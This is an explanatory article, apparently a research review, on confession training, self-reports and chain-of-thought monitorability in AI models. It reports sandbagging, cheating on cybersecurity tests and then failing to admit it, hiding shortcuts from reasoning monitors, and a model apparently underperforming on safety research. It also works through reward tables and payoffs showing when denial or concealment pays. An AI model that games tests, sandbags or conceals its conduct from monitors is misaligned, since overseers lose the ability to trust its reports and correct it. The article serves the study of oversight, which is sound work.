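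A model may also accurately describe what it did without regarding it as wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models for cheating during cybersecurity tests, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had attempted to cheat didn't consistently acknowledge it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, possibly through real misunderstanding. AISI used ordinary follow-up questions, so this is evidence about self-reports in general and not about confession training. It still suggests that a confession should describe the relevant actions, not only say whether they were wrong.

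Confession training seemed to make the reports worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and some models respond to this by answering questions wrongly on purpose. After training, the model's confessions less often counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues found that most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

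This omission matters because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary error. Faithful reasoning has to include why the model acted as it did, which a list of objectives and failures leaves out. A judge can easily confirm that an answer is wrong, but to confirm the motive it might have to rerun the same questions without the threat. The confession reward is therefore weakest for the motive, which is the hardest part of the report to check.

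### When the judge can't see the fault

As models improve, they may commit faults that no judge would find. Honesty then becomes the worse strategy if the judge rejects honest admissions more often than it catches false denials. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that a model tampered with a measurement, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation and marking it inaccurate. Denial then earns an average reward of 0.999, compared with 0.95 for admission. The model could also do well by admitting a few small faults and leaving out the tampering, because the judge would consider the list complete.

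A model can earn the reward by reporting what happened or by reporting what a judge would conclude from reading the transcript. The two reports are the same whenever the judge would reach the right conclusion. When the judge would be wrong, predicting the judge's conclusion earns more, so training would favor that habit if reward alone decided the outcome. The model could still learn to report honestly if it starts with a strong tendency to do so, or if it can't predict the judge well.

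Developers can make the judge harder to predict by giving it more computation than the model has. They can also plant faults and reward the model for reporting them, including ones that a judge would normally miss. This training helps with other faults only if the habit of reporting carries over to them, and a capable model may recognize which faults are planted.

Another option is to give the model a bonus for admitting serious faults. In the tampering example, a bonus of just over 5% of the normal reward makes admission the better strategy. But if the judge understands only 20% of honest explanations, the bonus has to be about four times the normal reward. A model that did nothing wrong could then gain by inventing a fault if the judge believed it more than 20% of the time.

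#### An experiment on paying for admissions

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study the same trade-off in a different task. A model looks at a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input that exposes the bug. The reward program never checks the first answer, which always earns b. The second earns r if the input works. If the model's inputs work with probability p, reporting a bug is better than bluffing when

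pr > b

For confessions, b is the average reward for a false denial, r is the reward for a verified admission, and p is the chance that the judge verifies an admission. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition on code, logic problems and mathematics questions the model could decline to answer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty.

Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's evidence improved quickly enough. In nine pairs of runs on logic problems, one run in each pair rewarded the model for valid evidence and the other gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty survived in five of the nine runs that rewarded valid evidence and collapsed in all nine with random rewards. Even after a collapse, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could largely tell the two kinds of problem apart, so the model still represented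 the distinction it had stopped reporting.

Runs slightly above the threshold often moved toward bluffing at first, because "correct" is the right answer for half the functions, and learning to say it for those made the model say it for buggy ones too. Confession training might have a similar early problem, since a report of full compliance is accurate whenever the answer has no faults.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite mistake, with models reporting bugs in correct functions. With pr/b at 2, two code models still labeled about 79% of correct functions as correct at the end of training. With pr/b at 3, they labeled only 45% and 52% as correct. A developer who wants honest confessions therefore can't just keep raising the reward for admitting faults.

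### Using a confession without punishing it

Separate rewards protect a confession only within training. If a developer uses confessions to decide which behavior to train away, an admission again counts against the model. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would favor both models that behave well and models that misbehave and hide it.

Using confessions to repair the task carries less of this risk. If many confessions describe the same way of fooling a test, the developer can fix the test without penalizing the responses that revealed the problem. The fix still removes the reward for the hack, but it does so whether or not a model confesses.

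### Confessions compared with the chain of thought

A confession can also reveal things the chain of thought leaves out. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model answered with no chain of thought. When confessing, the model can draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer, which a separate monitor can't access. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested how much these activations help, for instance by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with confessions about another model's.

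They compared confessions with chains of thought on OpenAI's g-mean² score, which measures how well a monitor detects particular properties of a model's behavior. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its score. Some of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. Such influence doesn't necessarily breach any instruction, so there was little reason for a confession to include it. Barak and colleagues expect tests of reward hacking to be a fairer comparison.

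As the hint tests illustrate, a confession is generally limited to the questions in its template, and its judge can reward completeness only for objectives it recognizes. Suppose a model chooses a software library partly because an earlier document praised it. No instruction forbids this, so a full and honest list of objectives might omit it. A chain of thought might include it, because nobody decides in advance what a chain of thought should cover. The confession's section for uncertainties and judgment calls leaves some room for unexpected information, but the model still has to recognize what is worth reporting.

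### Other ways to train self-reports

Developers can also use examples to train a model to report honestly. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which it answered factual questions, sometimes wrongly, and admitted its mistakes in response to follow-up questions. They then gave the model a hidden objective alongside the user's task, had it work under monitoring, and questioned it afterwards. Their detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objectives and false alarms, was 0.98 for the trained model and 0 for the original, which lied. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its hidden objective.

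The deliberate mistakes in *Spilling the Beans* lowered the model's accuracy on the training questions, but they seem to have been necessary. Without them, the training reportedly had almost no effect on later honesty, perhaps because the original model already gave honest follow-up answers about simple facts, leaving nothing to correct. If so, confession training would also have limited effect on tasks where the model is already willing to confess.

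Researchers at Anthropic got similar benefits from training a model to answer follow-up questions honestly. Its average honesty on five unrelated tests rose from 27% to 52%. They also tried to create a section of the output where the model would tell only the truth. This worked no better than general honesty training, and the model told the same lies there that it had learned to tell elsewhere. Rewarding a separate section only for honesty may therefore not be enough to make a model treat that section differently.

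Asking for a separate record without training is even weaker. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a report that the model wrote in the same response as its answer, and the report mirrored the accompanying prose. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* trains the reporting directly, and its abstract describes agents that learned to send a visible signal when they misbehaved covertly, including in situations unlike their training.

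The separation is stronger when the report has some weights of its own. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a small set of weights that stays inactive while the model answers. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), these weights switch on once the answer is complete, and the model then reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. The method detected misbehavior with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in a reward model. Some of that accuracy may come from shortcuts in the training examples, which another model wrote.

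Models can also admit to traits they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. Suppose one model in 20 had such a trait and always admitted it. If the other models falsely admitted it 20% of the time, about four in five admissions would be false. At a rate of 2.5%, about one in three would be false.

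## What training runs on frontier models show

Most of the experiments so far used small models, or rewards that researchers designed for the test. Developers publish less about how they train their largest models, and little of what they publish comes from controlled comparisons. One report describes an accident, and others compare successive models, which usually differ in size, data and design as well as in their rewards.

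### A rise in faithfulness that leveled off

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether rewarding correct answers makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The researchers asked a model each question twice, the second time with a hint, such as fake metadata containing an answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. The faithfulness score is the percentage of these cases in which it did.

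That was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average across all types of hint, and DeepSeek's R1 averaged 39%. On the more troubling hints, including one that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access, Claude scored 41% and R1 19%.

Anthropic expected training on harder problems to make a model more likely to write down what influenced it, because the model would rely more on its written reasoning. The researchers took an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rewarded it for correct answers to difficult math and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of multiple-choice questions and 41% on another. It then leveled off at 28% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 20% on GPQA, which covers advanced science. If the 63% gain led to the 28% plateau and the 41% gain to the 20% plateau, the model started at about 17% on MMLU and 14% on GPQA.

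This was a planned experiment, but it compared earlier and later versions of one model, not two models trained with different rewards. The model gets the same reward for its answer whether or not it mentions a hint, so one would expect a plateau, and any increase has to be a side effect of relying more on written reasoning. Anthropic notes that the test questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, so the theory of necessary steps gives no reason to expect the model to mention the hint in one.

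Harder questions might produce higher scores, but even reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can omit something that influenced it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring why a model gave an answer from monitoring which steps it took. Anthropic's hints test only the first, so a score of 28% doesn't mean 72% of the model's written steps were false.

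In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The reward again depended only on the answer. The models learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model answering a question about what increases cancer risk sees a hint that the answer is fish, then writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Turpin and colleagues got a similar result from the model they had not prepared, which made very few honest admissions at the start, so training had few to reinforce.

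### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Penalizing a model for discussing shortcuts in its chain of thought can also make its reasoning less faithful, because the penalty applies to mentioning a shortcut rather than taking one.

Some made-up rewards show the difference. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the penalty is 0.5:

| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty for the mention | Penalty for the act |
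|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Make a real attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Penalizing a model for taking a shortcut makes a real attempt its best strategy. If the penalty applies only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the model may do somewhat more honest work, because an open shortcut earns less than a real attempt, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it never applies to unmentioned shortcuts.

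A developer who counts only the shortcuts a model mentions can therefore overestimate how much the penalty reduced shortcuts and miss a rise in unmentioned ones. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, in the same number of attempts, it takes 60 and mentions 30. Mentions have fallen by two thirds, but shortcuts have fallen by only 40%, and unmentioned ones have tripled from 10 to 30.

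OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports related effects in trained models when developers penalized the reasoning directly, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports them when developers judged only the outputs.

In a less worrying case, OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from what it sees), though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

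This doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of deliberate penalties. A grader that sees the reasoning but seldom changes its score because of an admission would put much less pressure on the model to stop making admissions than a deliberate penalty would.

### Monitorability during training

To follow such changes systematically, developers need to measure them in the same way each time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, of three types:

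- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and ask whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests.

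The score, g-mean², comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In its basic form, it multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that never raises an alarm scores 0, even if cheating is so rare that the monitor is nearly always right.

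OpenAI tracked this score through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early and then changed little. There were no matched runs under other rewards for comparison, and OpenAI warns that much more training could still reduce monitorability.

The averages also hide some declines. On tests where the models needed less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gives away the answer, the chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. This fits the idea that outcome rewards preserve written reasoning mainly where the model needs it.

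#### Longer reasoning and what it costs

When OpenAI varied how much a model reasoned on the same set of tests, longer reasoning generally made the model easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer than faithful ones seems to contradict this, but it came from comparing different responses from the same model. Anthropic also found that faithfulness was lower on harder questions. Harder questions probably produce longer reasoning too, so difficulty could explain both of Anthropic's findings. OpenAI's comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of length.

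In a more controlled experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model gives up a little capability and uses more computation on each answer, a loss OpenAI calls the *monitorability tax*. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well.

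A developer under pressure to cut costs has a reason to choose a larger model that reasons less. This choice can make the model harder to monitor, even if no reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer without the new chain of thought. The models' answers to the user therefore revealed less than their reasoning did, which was one reason for rewarding honest confessions.

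### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

By late 2026, pre-release tests of new models showed several of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than the team had expected.

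One of these properties is the need to write out steps. AISI measured it with math problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would take to solve it. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

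*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and got a similar result. It estimated that the model succeeds half the time, without written reasoning, on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this task length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

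The second property is how little control models have over what they write in their reasoning. Developers measure this by asking a model to follow an instruction about its chain of thought, and a low success rate is reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI still found low rates across several frontier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the later figures from OpenAI's tests, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

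| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI also found that recent models have more control but still have trouble maintaining it when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

In the system card describing GPT-6 Astra's safety tests, OpenAI reports that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Google has acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's next model was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

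AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

#### Where the trend comes from

These comparisons between models don't show what caused the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tries to separate the causes by studying the two properties at different stages of training. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

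Perplexity, the measure of pretraining used here, reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because a model that predicts text better is usually more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

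Architecture can affect how much a model needs to write, because under the theory of necessary steps, a fixed stack of layers limits what the model can do before it has to write. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. This would let it do more serial work before each token and so reduce its need to write.

If pretraining and architecture cause much of the trend, then no rule about grading the reasoning will prevent it. Outcome-based training would still reward correct answers, but the model would need fewer written steps to reach them.

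The evidence about control is less consistent. OpenAI's March study found that control decreased quickly with more post-training (the training after pretraining), but its November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The studies tested different models, and the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

How much a model's control over its reasoning affects monitoring is also uncertain. OpenAI calls both control and monitorability imperfect proxies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models, using six of OpenAI's evaluations, and found that their relationship depended on both the kind of control and the evaluation. The Russian business publication Инк reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

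### Whether to reward the chain of thought at all

These findings have led to a dispute over whether developers should read the chain of thought but never let it affect the reward, or should reward a model for disclosing its reasoning.

The best evidence for leaving a model's reasoning alone in training is OpenAI's controlled comparison from March 2025. OpenAI trained one model with a penalty whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning, and another without the penalty. The penalized model cheated less and solved more tasks properly, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained. OpenAI therefore advised against applying strong optimization pressure to the reasoning of frontier models. Google likewise avoids training directly against its monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

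Another argument for keeping admissions out of the reward is that this preserves the reasoning's value as evidence. If admissions never affect the reward and a monitor finds few of them, there is some reason to think that the model had little to admit. Once the reward depends on the monitor's verdict, few alarms could mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned what the monitor looks for, and the developer needs another way to tell which.

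Supporters of rewarding disclosure can reply that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't protect it. Faithfulness leveled off at 28% and 20% when Anthropic rewarded only answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that a flawed task reward is enough to make reasoning less useful to monitors. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon became harder to monitor even though their developers try to avoid grading the chain of thought. And if each generation of models needs written steps less, a reward that is neutral about writing them gives models less and less incentive to do so.

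The best experimental evidence for these schemes comes from Anwar and colleagues, who first degraded the reasoning of three models and then trained them with an information reward. The reward improved monitorability in all three, without training against a monitor. They also report that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These experiments directly test rewarding informative reasoning, but not at the scale of a frontier training run.

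OpenAI's 2025 study partly supports applying training pressure to the reasoning, since light pressure produced models that were both more capable and better aligned. But OpenAI advised extreme caution even with light pressure, because a developer would find it hard to notice when a model began to hide its intent.

The disagreement is partly about which behavior is rewarded. OpenAI's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning misconduct, while the information reward encourages reasoning that helps predict the output. Evidence that penalties of the first kind suppress disclosure therefore doesn't show that information rewards would too. Information rewards have succeeded on small models, but they may not remain safe under the much longer training of a frontier model, where a policy has more chances to find flaws in the reward.

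Rewarding admissions can also make the shortcut more attractive relative to a real attempt. In the table of made-up rewards, suppose the developer removes the penalty and adds 0.2 for a true admission. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it now earns 1.2, compared with 1.0 for not mentioning it and 0.6 for a real attempt. The model does better by admitting the shortcut than by hiding it, but the shortcut's lead over a real attempt has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. The developer still has to fix the flaw in the task, and has to confirm each admission by some means other than the reasoning. If nobody can confirm a shortcut, the developer must either withhold the bonus or reward false admissions as well.

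Rewarding a separate confession avoids some of this conflict, because the developer can reward honesty without grading the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues, whose paper several researchers from the main companies signed, asked developers to consider how each training decision affects monitorability, but took no absolute position for or against such rewards. By September 2026, people who had written that paper together were arguing publicly about GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

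### Explanations that the observations can't separate

No published result compares frontier models that differ only in whether the reward excludes the chain of thought or includes a bonus for disclosure. To make this comparison, a developer would have to train several copies of the same pretrained model on the same problems with the same task reward. The developer would also have to count shortcuts without reading the reasoning, for example by running hidden tests on the code. Otherwise, if a model mentioned fewer shortcuts, the developer couldn't tell whether it had taken fewer or had just stopped disclosing some of them.

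Differences between released models can have many causes. GPT-6 Astra differs from its predecessors in more than its reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its lower monitorability whether OpenAI's policy on rewards failed or prevented a larger decline. Similarly, the stable results from the two earlier runs show that monitorability can persist through frontier training, but not that leaving the reasoning unrewarded preserved it.

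Capability tests also don't show how a model usually behaves. AISI measured models' control over their reasoning by giving them explicit instructions, and published no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

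A missing reason in the chain of thought is especially hard to interpret. All five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, in 475 runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and some wrote almost nothing before it. They may have left a decision out of the chain of thought, made it without reasoning in writing, or never considered whether the action was allowed.

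OpenAI faced the same ambiguity when its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented a task as safety research, compared with about 16% when it presented a matched task as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misalignment.

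Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspect but doesn't openly refuse them. Telling the model to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Comparing matched tasks established that the wording changed the quality of the work, but the model's reasoning didn't reveal why. Rewarding disclosure could help only if the model had a reason it could report and the developer could check the report.
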